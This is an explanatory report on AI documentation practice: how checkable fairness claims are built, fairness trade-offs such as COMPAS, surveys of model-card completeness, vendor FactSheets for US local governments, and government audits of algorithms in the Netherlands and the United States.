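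Arnold and colleagues wrote an example FactSheet for an imaginary company that verifies fingerprints. The company reports an equal error rate of 3.7%, meaning that at one setting it wrongly accepts 3.7% of impostors and wrongly rejects 3.7% of genuine users. It names the public dataset it used, so anyone with access to the service can repeat the test. Its fairness claim is much weaker. It tested its own employees and other office workers in the building, who included men and women of various ages and skin tones, and "did not observe any systematic differential performance". It doesn't say how many people it tested or how large a difference it would have noticed. Elsewhere, it says that fingerprint checks work less well for people with a history of manual labour, who are probably scarce in an office building. Arnold and colleagues expected real suppliers to give more detail, but the example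 shows that a supplier can fill in a good template and still make a fairness claim that nobody can test.

### What a checkable claim contains

A company that sells AI to US local governments claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" in a questionnaire modelled on IBM's FactSheets. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) quote this claim in *Disclosure or Marketing?* and note that readers need both a dataset and a measure to interpret a performance claim. The performance question in the questionnaire, which is available from the City of San José, asks for the performance measures, the current level of performance and how the user can monitor it. It does not mention test data or groups, and bias has a separate question, so a company can answer the performance question fully without saying who was in the test.

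A fairness claim can be checked only if it states seven things: the model version, the test data, the groups, the measure, the decision threshold (the cut-off at which the system acts), the result with its uncertainty, and the date. The example below is a chatbot that answers residents' questions about city services, and every detail in the right-hand column is invented.

| Field | Original claim | Checkable version (invented) |
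|---|---|---|
| Model version | Not stated | 3.2 |
| Test data | "Internal testing" | 2,200 questions, picked at random from those that residents of five cities typed between January and June 2026, and not used in training |
| Groups | Not stated | 1,900 questions in English and 300 in Spanish |
| Measure | "Response accuracy" | Share of the chatbot's answers that two city employees, working separately, both judged correct under the city's published rules |
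| Decision threshold | Not stated | The chatbot answers if its confidence score is at least 0.7 and otherwise passes the question to staff; it passed on 100 questions in each language |
| Result and uncertainty | 90% | English: 1,656 of 1,800 answers correct, or 92% (95% confidence interval 91% to 93%). Spanish: 144 of 200, or 72% (65% to 78%) |
| Date | Not stated | 14 September 2026 |

The original claim is still true in this version, because 1,800 of the 2,000 answers were correct. But 28% of the Spanish answers were wrong, compared with 8% of the English ones.

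At its decision threshold, the chatbot also passed a third of the Spanish questions to staff, compared with about 5% of the English ones. Of all the questions people asked, including those passed to staff, it correctly answered 87% in English and only 48% in Spanish. A company could probably raise its published accuracy by raising the threshold so that the chatbot answered only the easiest questions, but residents would then wait longer for a member of staff.

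A city can now test the claim. If it puts its own Spanish questions to version 3.2 and only half of 200 answers are correct, the shortfall is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the company's figure is wrong or the city's residents ask harder questions, and the description of the test data should help the city find out which. The confidence interval accounts only for chance in the choice of questions. It would not show whether the two employees had misread the rules, so the city may also want to see a sample of their judgements.

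The city can tell from the version and date whether the results still apply. The San José questionnaire also asks whether users can stay on their current model and what documentation comes with a new one.

Even a claim with all seven parts may be false. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card depends on the integrity of its creators, and they thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results. They also recommend outside audits and test data that includes public datasets others can use. However, a developer can train its model on public test data and get an excellent score, and publishing residents' real questions may reveal private details. A buyer can avoid both problems by keeping its own test questions secret, provided that the contract gives it the right to run the test and publish the result.

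### Why the card must name its fairness measure

"Equally accurate for both groups" can mean several things. In Mitchell and colleagues' example of surveillance, the people who run the system may care most about a low false negative rate, because they want to miss few suspects, while the people being watched may care more about a low false positive rate. The researchers recommend reporting all the main error rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritized.

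A developer often can't make all of these rates equal, even with good data and the best intentions. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with a short equation:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate (the share of people in the group who should be flagged), and FNR is the false negative rate (the share of those people whom the model misses).

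The equation follows from counting. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 30%, there are 300 true cases. If the FNR is 0.4, the model catches 60% of them, or 180. If precision is 0.6, four in every ten flags are wrong, so those 180 correct flags come with 120 false ones. The other 700 people should not be flagged, so the false positive rate is 120 out of 700, or about 17%. The table repeats the calculation for a group with a base rate of 10%.

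| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases per 1,000 people | 300 | 100 |
| True cases flagged | 180 | 60 |
| Other people flagged | 120 | 40 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 120/700, about 17% | 40/900, about 4% |

The model is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of true cases in each, but an innocent person in the first group is almost four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second. If the base rates differ, and the model catches some true cases and flags some innocent people, at least one of precision, miss rate and false positive rate must differ between the groups.

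The developer could close the gap in false positive rates by flagging fewer people in the first group. If precision stayed at 60%, the model would then miss about 84% of the true cases in that group. The developer could instead wrongly flag more people in the second group, which would reduce precision there to 28%. A better model might wrongly flag only 31 people in the first group while still catching 180 true cases. Both error rates would then be equal across the groups, but precision would be 85% in the first and 60% in the second.

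Chouldechova responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a high-risk score as white defendants who did not reoffend. In the data, from Broward County in Florida, the false positive rates were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 28% and 48%. Critics of ProPublica's analysis replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for either race. Chouldechova's figures support both sides, since they also imply a precision of about 62% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The recorded rates of reoffending were 51% and 39%. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan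 and Manish Raghavan, independently reached a related result at about the same time.

The equation doesn't determine which measure should be equal. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, and the choice depends on what happens to people who are flagged. She considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence. If the sentence were six months longer, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average 1.3 months more than white defendants who would not have reoffended (six months times the 22-point gap in false positive rates). If the high-risk group received help finding work instead, a false positive would do far less harm, and people might worry more about those the score missed.

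The equation also doesn't account for every disparity. In the benefits office, about 9% of applicants in both groups were dishonest, so different base rates can't explain why honest people in Group B faced four times as many false flags. A card should therefore give each group's base rate and its source, since uneven policing can distort recorded rates.

Naming a measure still doesn't explain why a gap would be wrong or who it would harm. Ghosh and Wilson found that 155 of the 189 papers they reviewed on AI bias gave no working definition of bias beyond a technical one. A developer who copies a measure from such a paper may report it correctly without knowing whether it captures the harm that matters in a particular setting, such as a benefits office.

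### Proposals to redesign the card

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) finds that datasheets already cover some of the information needed for security and proposes adding only a few questions. *AI Data Development* (2025) instead grades the answers. For example, a clear statement of a dataset's purpose earns one point, a vague one earns none and a missing one loses a point. Such a score could discourage vague phrases like "internal testing", but it could also give a point to a clear answer that is false.

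Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, propose a broader revision. They compared 26 AI ethics guidelines with three documentation templates and with published model cards, and drew up a list of 43 requirements. They suspect that developers write little about ethics partly because it was a vague topic near the end of the original model card. Their list breaks the topic into specific requests, such as explaining how the developer will keep the model accurate after release. Of the three templates, only IBM's FactSheets included this request. A developer can therefore complete a model card without explaining how anyone would notice drift after release.

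The most detailed recent proposal concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, retrain and redistribute. A small company might train such a model further on its customer emails and use it to sort complaints. Winecoff and Bogen note that documentation can help outside developers like this one decide which tests to run. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual cards don't give these developers enough information.

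They looked at the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a card, but the safety sections often relied on general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, without saying what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed. Many cards also leave out which other models were used to develop the model, which Chae and colleagues call its heritage. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or use another model to grade its answers, and the new model may pick up the other model's biases. The company sorting complaints can't look for inherited faults if it doesn't know which models were used.

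The proposed safety card would list the models that influenced the documented model and explain how, describe who or what supplied the feedback during training, and report how the model behaved when testers tried to misuse it. It would also include a warning that the results apply only to that release. Anyone who retrains the model would have to test it again and update or replace the card, because further training can weaken safeguards.

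Chae and colleagues also want to change the legal terms. A card can state that a model is unsuitable for medical advice, but this doesn't bind anyone. Some developers publish a separate acceptable-use policy, but only about a fifth of the 500 models' cards mentioned one. Most of the models came with a permissive open-source licence, such as Apache 2.0, that grants broad rights and may override such a policy. The researchers drafted a version of that licence with an acceptable-use policy attached.

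They anticipate the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as nutrition labels, often fail to inform people, and reply that the readers of model cards are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. This is a fair point about software developers, but less convincing for a small organisation with no specialist staff. The proposed card is also long, with dozens of boxes to tick, although its designers warn against overwhelming people with detail.

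It asks for less on fairness than the original card does. The developer ticks boxes to show that it tested for demographic bias and stereotypes, then names the benchmark (a standard test) and summarises the findings and known limitations. The form doesn't ask for error rates by group, the decision threshold or confidence intervals, and numerical safety results are optional. A buyer who wants to check a fairness claim would need the seven fields and the information on heritage.

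Longer forms give developers a reason to automate the writing. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tested cards that a language model wrote from the files published with each AI model. A jury of language models judged every section correct in 26 of 48 cards and found an average of 1.4 incorrect sections in the other 22. Generating cards this way could save a lot of work on details such as licences and training settings. But the jury checked each section only against the files that the card cited, so a card would pass if it repeated a claim such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" from one of those files.

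## How complete are the documents that developers and vendors publish?

Most widely used AI models now come with some documentation. It usually explains how the developer built the model, but much less often reports how well the model works for different groups of people. Estimates of how much is missing vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. Some search for a heading or a keyword, so a document that mentions bias in one sentence counts as covering it. Others judge whether the text gives readers useful information, and they find far less coverage.

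### Model cards on Hugging Face

The first large count, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022, or about 43%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so people who downloaded a model could usually read something about it, though the average card was only 191 words long. The researchers used software to search each card for keywords that marked the usual sections.

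| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even when a card had the right section, the section often contained little. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections gave results, so about 4% of all cards had results there, although some developers may have put theirs under another heading. The results were usually averages for a whole test set. Liang and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, requires results by sex, race and age from clinical trials. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 appeared to be standard text that model-building software had inserted automatically.

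The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with sections on limitations and evaluation were falling.

By January 2026, 498 of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined had a card. The researchers also searched the models' documentation for safety-related keywords. They found keywords from the category that includes harmful bias for only 183 models (37%), compared with 256 for the category on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

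A card's coverage depended mainly on who wrote it. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Qwen accounts for 96 of the 500 most popular models, so a change to Alibaba's usual card would affect nearly a fifth of them.

*AI Transparency Atlas* reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards and graded each of 11 topics as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. This gives more information than a keyword search, which can't distinguish a warning from a test result. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its test measures and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety testing and about 60% covered bias and fairness, but often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can make sense of the model's outputs. The researchers say that safety-critical topics often appear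 on fewer than half of cards, but among the figures they give, only the one for interpretability is that low.

The same researchers found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A keyword search can easily miss a topic that a developer covered under an unusual heading, which may partly explain the low figures for 2022.

Puhlfürß and colleagues applied a stricter standard, checking ten model cards against their list of 43 requirements. Five came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten gave information about the quality of the data, the training or the results. None met any of the four fairness requirements, which cover how affected people took part in development and how the developer looked for bias in the data, during training and in the output. Some cards included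 a warning that the model might be biased, but no details of how the developer had looked for bias or tried to reduce it. Only one card reported on an audit.

Ten cards is a small sample, and one researcher did most of the classification in each round. Larger studies that the team consulted did find some cards with information of this kind. Still, half of the ten cards were included because other researchers had considered them good examples, so the lack of any fairness testing is hard to attribute to chance.

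A hiring model's card might have a section headed "Bias" that reads, in full, "This model may reflect biases in its training data." Chae and colleagues' search would probably count it. The section would rank as merely mentioned on the three-grade scale and would meet none of Puhlfürß and colleagues' fairness requirements. An employer could not learn from it whether the model favoured men.

The largest recent dataset comes from *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026), a project to build software that writes model cards. The project collected 123,013 cards in August 2025, all for generative models with a linked scientific paper. A language model sorted the text of each card into eight fields, including model details, intended use, training data and caveats, and gave each entry a confidence rating of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. An empty field scored 0, and a field that did not apply to the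 model scored 1. The card's score was the average across all eight fields.

The safety, ethics and performance fields contributed almost nothing to the scores. In this scheme, the safety field covers bias analysis and fairness measures, and the performance field includes numerical measures of bias, so the fields where a reader would look for evidence of bias were nearly empty. Dataset cards were more complete, but mainly because they had more technical detail. They were weaker on privacy, legal and ethical questions, and limitations.

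The score has its own weaknesses. It depends on the language model's confidence in what it extracted, which doesn't show whether the developer's statement is true. It also weights every field equally, so a developer loses no more for leaving out all safety information than for leaving out the intended use.

The finding on performance seems to contradict the review of 100 cards, where more than 90% included test measures. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap. The review deliberately covered many kinds of model, whereas 79% of Zhang and colleagues' cards were for text-generation models, which tended to have less complete cards. Their performance field also covers more than ordinary test scores, including factual accuracy and robustness. Some developers may have reported their results only in the linked paper, so readers who rely on the card alone would miss them.

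Studies also differ on whether popular models are better documented. Zhang and colleagues found that models with more likes and downloads tended to have more complete cards. The rank correlation was 0.41 for likes and 0.29 for downloads, on a scale where 0 means no overall tendency to rise together and 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. Chae and colleagues found practically no link between a model's downloads and the number of safety-related keywords in its documentation. Both findings can be right because Chae and colleagues looked only at the 500 most popular models and only at safety. So a company choosing among well-known models can't treat popularity as a sign that the developer has documented the risks.

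### The largest developers

The leading companies write much longer documents. Free Systems' website *Model Cards* covers the documents for 28 models that nine companies released between April 2025 and September 2026. It puts the document for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, nearly 150 times the length of the average Hugging Face card in 2022.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It used 100 transparency indicators, each with notes on what a company had to disclose to satisfy it. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Seven companies in the middle, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, averaged 36.

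Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training, how people use their models and what effects the models have. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary of the results from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that the 13 companies share little or no information about their models' impact on society.

Developers were more willing to publish test results, but often gave too little detail for an outsider to repeat the test. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, so a good score may only mean that the model had already seen the answers.

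The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two years are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several others harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, came last. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

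The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. Seven of the 13 companies prepared reports for the researchers, who gathered the information themselves for the other six. Companies that prepared reports scored considerably higher, and none of the three lowest scorers had prepared one. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

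The 2025 edition of the index is a poor guide to bias because none of its 100 indicators mentions it. The two earlier editions had indicators on tests for unintentional harm, with bias as an example. The researchers have since merged these into general indicators on whether a company lists the risks it considered and tests for them. Judging by the indicators' short definitions, a company could score well by reporting thorough tests for other risks and none for bias.

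Transparency scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. *AI Transparency Atlas*, which also reviewed Hugging Face cards, used three language models to score the public documentation of 50 AI models. xAI, which had 14 points out of 100 on the index, scored about 80% in this exercise. Almost half of the Atlas's 100 points were for safety tests and critical risks, such as help with cyberattacks, whereas much of the index concerns data, computing power and use. Only 3 points were for evaluations of fairness and bias, so a company could publish nothing on the subject and still score 97.

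Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on bias itself in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, for seven subjects, including privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. They also separated bias in the sense of stereotypes and harmful associations, such as a chatbot assuming every nurse is a woman, from unequal performance between groups, such as a chatbot answering questions less accurately in Spanish.

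Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and that their reporting on bias was declining. Outside researchers covered bias and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

The contrast between developers and outsiders comes partly from how the team found its sources. The team gathered developers' reports on any subject, but found many of the outside studies by searching for papers on each of the seven subjects and keeping only peer-reviewed ones. A paper found in a search for bias evaluations will naturally cover bias in more detail than a general release report. The difference in search methods doesn't explain the decline in the developers' own reporting.

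Outside tests can partly make up for that decline, since anyone with access to a model can compare its answers about different groups. But outsiders can't reliably find out where the training data came from or how the company treated the people who labelled it. Developers said in interviews that such disclosures were a low priority unless they helped sell the product or the law required them.

### What vendors tell local governments

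Developers write public model cards for no specific reader, whereas a vendor that fills in a form for a city is answering a particular buyer's questions and might give better answers. Kuehnert and colleagues tested this with the AI FactSheet, the questionnaire that San José publishes. Its 23 open-ended questions come from the GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies that a group of US state and local governments started in 2023. Vendors generally have to complete a FactSheet before they can join the coalition or sell to its members.

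The researchers collected 39 completed FactSheets up to October 2025. Two of them separately scored the answers on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights organisation. An answer scored 1 if it had little or no relevant information, 2 if it was partial and 3 if it was substantive. The two scorers settled disagreements by discussion. Because the form supplies every heading, the scores measure only what vendors wrote under the headings.

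Vendors did best at describing their product's purpose and limits, but even there, only 16 of the 39 earned the top score. Many clearly described a task, such as helping staff process permits or spotting run-down buildings.

Twenty-two of the 39 earned the lowest score for training data. One vendor wrote that its data was "collected with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Ten more earned the middle score, usually because they named the type of data but not where it came from or whom it represented. For example, one vendor trained its tool for reviewing building permits on past project files from municipal permit offices but did not name the municipalities. If the files came from suburbs full of new detached houses, the tool might make more mistakes in a city of old apartment blocks, and an official reading the FactSheet could not anticipate this.

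Reporting on performance was no better, with 21 of the 39 vendors giving no results. Of these, 18 named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. The other vendors gave figures, but none used a public dataset that a city could obtain to repeat the test. Some vendors reported business results instead, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Saving time may matter to a busy department, but it doesn't show whether a tool makes more mistakes about some residents than others.

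Most vendors also disclosed little about who oversees their systems and how. In response to the form's question about their approach to responsible AI, many left the answer blank, supplied a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

All 39 vendors had chosen to take part in a programme that promotes disclosure, and companies that did not join may behave differently. The scale was not designed for this form, so the researchers had to decide which answers to count under each topic. They also volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which gave them access to documents and people that outsiders rarely see.

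### Why vendors leave so much out

To find out why the answers were so thin, Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Many of the vendors saw the FactSheet as an advertisement. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms, and one vendor hoped that as many potential customers as possible would see theirs. A vendor writing for customers has more reason to describe benefits than to disclose a high error rate for one group.

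Vendors also worried about US freedom of information laws, which let the public, including competitors, request documents that a company sends to a government. "Everything's FOIAed", one vendor said, referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act. Even a form that a city keeps off the registry could therefore become public. Small companies felt this risk most, since they often have no legal department to advise them on what they can safely disclose.

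Vendors also did not want rivals to learn how they instruct their models, adapt them to a task or combine them with other software. One said of the company's methods, "that's our edge." This is a reasonable argument for keeping some technical details confidential, but a much weaker one for leaving out test results, because competitors can learn little about how a product works from its error rate. Buyers need to see poor results, even though a vendor may have commercial reasons to hide them.

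Many vendors couldn't answer some of the questions because they build their products on another company's foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and don't know what data that company used to train it. The city would have to ask the model's developer, with which it has no contract, and training data is one of the subjects on which these developers disclose least. Some vendors suggested adding a list of common foundation models to the form so that they could tick the one they used, which would at least tell cities which developer to ask.

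A vendor that relies on another company's model can still test its own product. For example, it can compare a chatbot's accuracy in English and Spanish without knowing how OpenAI trained the underlying model. Some vendors replied that performance depends heavily on how each customer uses the product. That is often true, but a vendor could report results from one customer or a realistic trial and describe the conditions.

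Buyers contributed to the problem too. Participants on both sides acknowledged that public bodies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers. A finance specialist in one city said they cared whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked. An AI programme manager in another was always thinking about training data, because they believed the technology put women and people of colour at greater risk. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete and leaves each government to judge the quality of the answers. A vendor can therefore meet the requirement with a vague answer, and buyers may never ask for a better one.

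AI Transparency Atlas attributes incomplete documentation partly to how companies are organized, because the necessary information is often scattered among engineers, safety teams and communications staff who work separately. It also cites the number of competing templates, which leaves developers to decide what to include and in how much detail.

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that an incomplete answer on the FactSheet can start a useful conversation, and they do not conclude that governments should abandon it. One vendor wrote that it dealt with algorithmic bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city could then ask who the reviewers are, what they look for and how often they overrule the system. An official recalled a vendor that answered imperfectly but openly because it trusted that the city was not trying to catch it out. The city and the vendor then worked together to improve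 the system.

This is a sensible way to use a weak document, but it works best for cities whose staff know what to ask. Most interviewees were already involved in the coalition and may be more willing than others to have such conversations. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that the coalition not certify a product's quality based on the FactSheet alone. They suggest combining it with independent audits, small trials and direct tests, and helping governments share their experience of particular products.

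Conversations can also create gaps in documentation. A vendor that fears freedom of information requests has a reason to give its most revealing answers by phone. The official who took the call may then understand the system's weaknesses well enough to buy it responsibly, but an auditor, a resident or the official's successor will find only the original form.

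## What do auditors find when they ask governments for the records?

Public auditors can demand internal files, and often they find no better record there than the vague one made public. Auditors in the Netherlands and the United States have found AI systems that nobody had checked for bias, and others that staff said they had checked, though they had kept no record of how.

Audits differ in how thoroughly they check records. Suppose the benefits office's file says that staff tested the fraud model for bias in March. An auditor who checks only that the "bias testing" box is filled in doesn't learn whether the test took place. She could also ask for the test report or, with access to the model and the data, repeat the test. Repeating a test takes much more work than reading a form, so an audit of dozens of agencies is unlikely to include it.

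### Basic requirements in the Netherlands

The Dutch government had no common set of requirements for its algorithms, so its national audit office, the Netherlands Court of Audit, wrote one in *Understanding algorithms*, published in January 2021. The framework has five parts. Under governance and accountability, auditors ask who is responsible for an algorithm and what the organisation has agreed with its suppliers. The questions on the model and its data include whether the data may be biased and whether anyone tests the output. One part covers privacy, and another covers IT controls such as passwords and logs. Ethics, the fifth part, applies across the other four, with questions such as whether a person can check the algorithm's decisions.

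The Court tested the framework on three systems: a decision tree that recommended extra checks on citizens' applications, a program that detected unusual objects for inspectors, and facial recognition that controlled entry to a site. The auditors could analyse all three, so none was a black box. However, they found that ministries thought mainly about the government's interests and took little account of ethics. The Court recommended clear quality requirements, written agreements and continuous monitoring. It noted that officials in nearly every ministry wanted more uniform terms and standards.

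The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) then applied the framework to nine algorithms in use, each at a different organisation. Only three met all the basic requirements.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Met all requirements |
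| Driver testing office | Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks benefit payments | Met all requirements |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| National Office for Identity Data | Judges the quality of passport photographs | Office could not verify the results; no agreement on who was responsible for what |
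| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | No agreement on who was responsible for what |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide on Covid-19 support for businesses | Weak IT controls |
| Tax administration's benefits department | Helps award housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

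The Court chose algorithms that carried high risks or had large effects on citizens and businesses, so its two-thirds failure rate can't be generalised to all Dutch government algorithms. An algorithm could also fail for reasons other than bias. Six of the nine organisations, for example, didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, which is a security risk.

The police and the passport office had the gaps most relevant to bias. A forecast based on recorded crime could keep sending officers back to the neighbourhoods they already patrol. The audit did not establish whether the Dutch system did this, and without a check for bias, the police could not have known either.

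The passport office had outsourced the development and management of its photo checker. If the software rejected good photographs of darker-skinned people more often than those of lighter-skinned people, the office might find out only from complaints. It could instead ask staff to judge a sample of photographs under the same rules and compare their decisions with the software's results, separately for people with lighter and darker skin. To do this, it would need a contract that gives it the software's result for each photograph.

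The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the problems, but the police and the migration service responded less readily. The Netherlands Court of Audit called their response "particularly worrying" because it seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions. It wanted the responsible minister to press both organisations to address the risks.

The Court also warned that switching an algorithm off can leave staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse. The Social Insurance Bank, for example, had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal budgets.

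### The Dutch student grant checks

The Court's audits examined how organisations controlled their algorithms, but did not compare outcomes for different groups of citizens. Investigators eventually made that comparison for Dutch student grants. DUO, the agency that pays the grants, gave more money to students who lived away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023, it used an algorithm to help pick out students who might be lying about where they lived, and inspectors visited some of them at home.

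The algorithm gave students a higher risk score if they were younger, took a vocational course rather than a university degree, or lived close to their parents. Origin was not one of the criteria, but these three acted as a proxy for it because students with a non-European migration background were more likely to take vocational courses and to live near their parents.

The criteria had some logic, since a student who claims to rent a room two streets from the family home has less obvious reason to move out than one who studies in another city. But DUO had relied largely on its staff's experience to choose the criteria, and it had too little evidence on file to justify them. That lack of evidence mattered legally, because a neutral rule that disadvantages one group is indirect discrimination unless the organisation can justify it objectively.

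In 2023, journalists reported that the students accused of fraud came overwhelmingly from migrant families. The consultancy PwC investigated for the government and concluded that the checks had indirectly discriminated against these students. DUO held no data on students' origins, so the non-profit Algorithm Audit obtained totals for each group from the national statistics office. Using these totals, it confirmed that students with a non-European background were more likely to receive a high risk score.

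*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, which covered more than 250,000 of these students, also tested a method for auditors who have no data on people's origins. Software clusters people with similar characteristics and looks for clusters that the algorithm treats differently. The method highlighted the disparity that investigators already knew about. The researchers also used simulations to show how such clusters can mislead, and regard the results as a starting point for experts to assess.

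The education minister apologised in March 2024. That November, the government announced it would repay about €61 million to more than 10,000 current and former students. An auditor could have read a complete and accurate list of the three criteria without suspecting bias. The case against DUO relied on comparing outcomes by students' origin and asking for the evidence behind each criterion.

### Complete forms at US Homeland Security

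US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, with standard information about each use. In 2023, GAO audited 23 agencies, 20 of which had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses in total. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and some left out whether a system was planned or running. GAO recommended that all 15 correct their inventories. It made recommendations of some kind to 19 agencies, of which ten agreed in full and most of the others agreed in part or took no position.

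One of the 15 was the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which is responsible for border control and immigration enforcement. DHS agreed to fix its inventory, but GAO found that gaps remained in the version it supplied in March 2024. In a separate audit, GAO checked the two cybersecurity uses that DHS had listed and found that one wasn't AI. DHS had not been verifying that its entries described AI. An auditor who only looked for blank fields could easily have missed the error.

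By February 2026, GAO had found that DHS's latest AI inventory contained the required information. This finding did not establish whether the systems were accurate or what effects they had (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026).

The entry for Mobile Fortify, an app used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), shows how little information a completed field may contain. Officers photograph a person's face, fingerprints or identity documents, and the app sends the images to matching systems at another DHS agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP). In the field on monitoring for harm to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, ICE wrote, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." It gave no monitoring results and no error rate. ICE also stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching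 models.

The answer about monitoring may well be true. To check, an auditor would need to read the protocols, see what the monitoring found and ask what ICE did about it. To find out whether the app misidentifies some groups more often, she would also need results for each group from tests run under conditions like those on the street. Those results would have to come from CBP or another body with access to the models.

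*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the public can't tell from the inventory how risky a particular system is or how it affects people. It also accuses DHS and ICE of failing to meet even the administration's own minimal transparency standards. GAO's finding doesn't answer these criticisms, because it concerned only whether the required information was present.

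The rules have also become less specific about bias. In 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to manage AI, explicitly required them to assess whether a system performed differently across demographic groups. EconoTimes reports that OMB's 2025 guidance does not repeat this requirement, although impact assessments must still include data on protected classes and plans to deal with negative effects. An agency could therefore complete its inventory entry without publishing a false positive rate for any group.

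Checking the entries in a public list also won't reveal which systems are missing from it. EconoTimes reports that the DHS inspector general found 66 AI uses in the department's internal inventory that DHS had left out of its public reporting without a formal justification. The FBI's senior AI official has said the bureau has 139 approved AI uses, which FedScoop reports is more than double the number in its public inventory.

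Some omissions from public AI lists are legitimate. In June 2025, the IRS, the US tax agency, had 126 active AI uses, and GAO found that 65 were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from publication. An auditor with the full list can check whether each exemption is justified, but citizens can't tell how many systems are missing unless someone publishes the total.

### Who decides that a system is low risk?

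Many rules sensibly require more documentation for riskier systems. A program that transcribes meetings doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that helps decide who receives a visa. But the organisation that uses the system is usually the first to rate its risk, and it can avoid a lot of work by choosing a low rating.

In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations for *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*. The organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using, were testing or had used. They said they had not weighed the opportunities of more than half of these systems against the risks, and they classified most of their systems as "minimal risk". The Court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, warned that organisations had an incentive to choose this label because it exempted them from some requirements. He called for some form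 of outside oversight.

The survey relied on organisations' own reports, and the Court did not test whether they had rated any particular system wrongly. Many low ratings were probably right, because about two thirds of the systems mainly supported internal work, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses.

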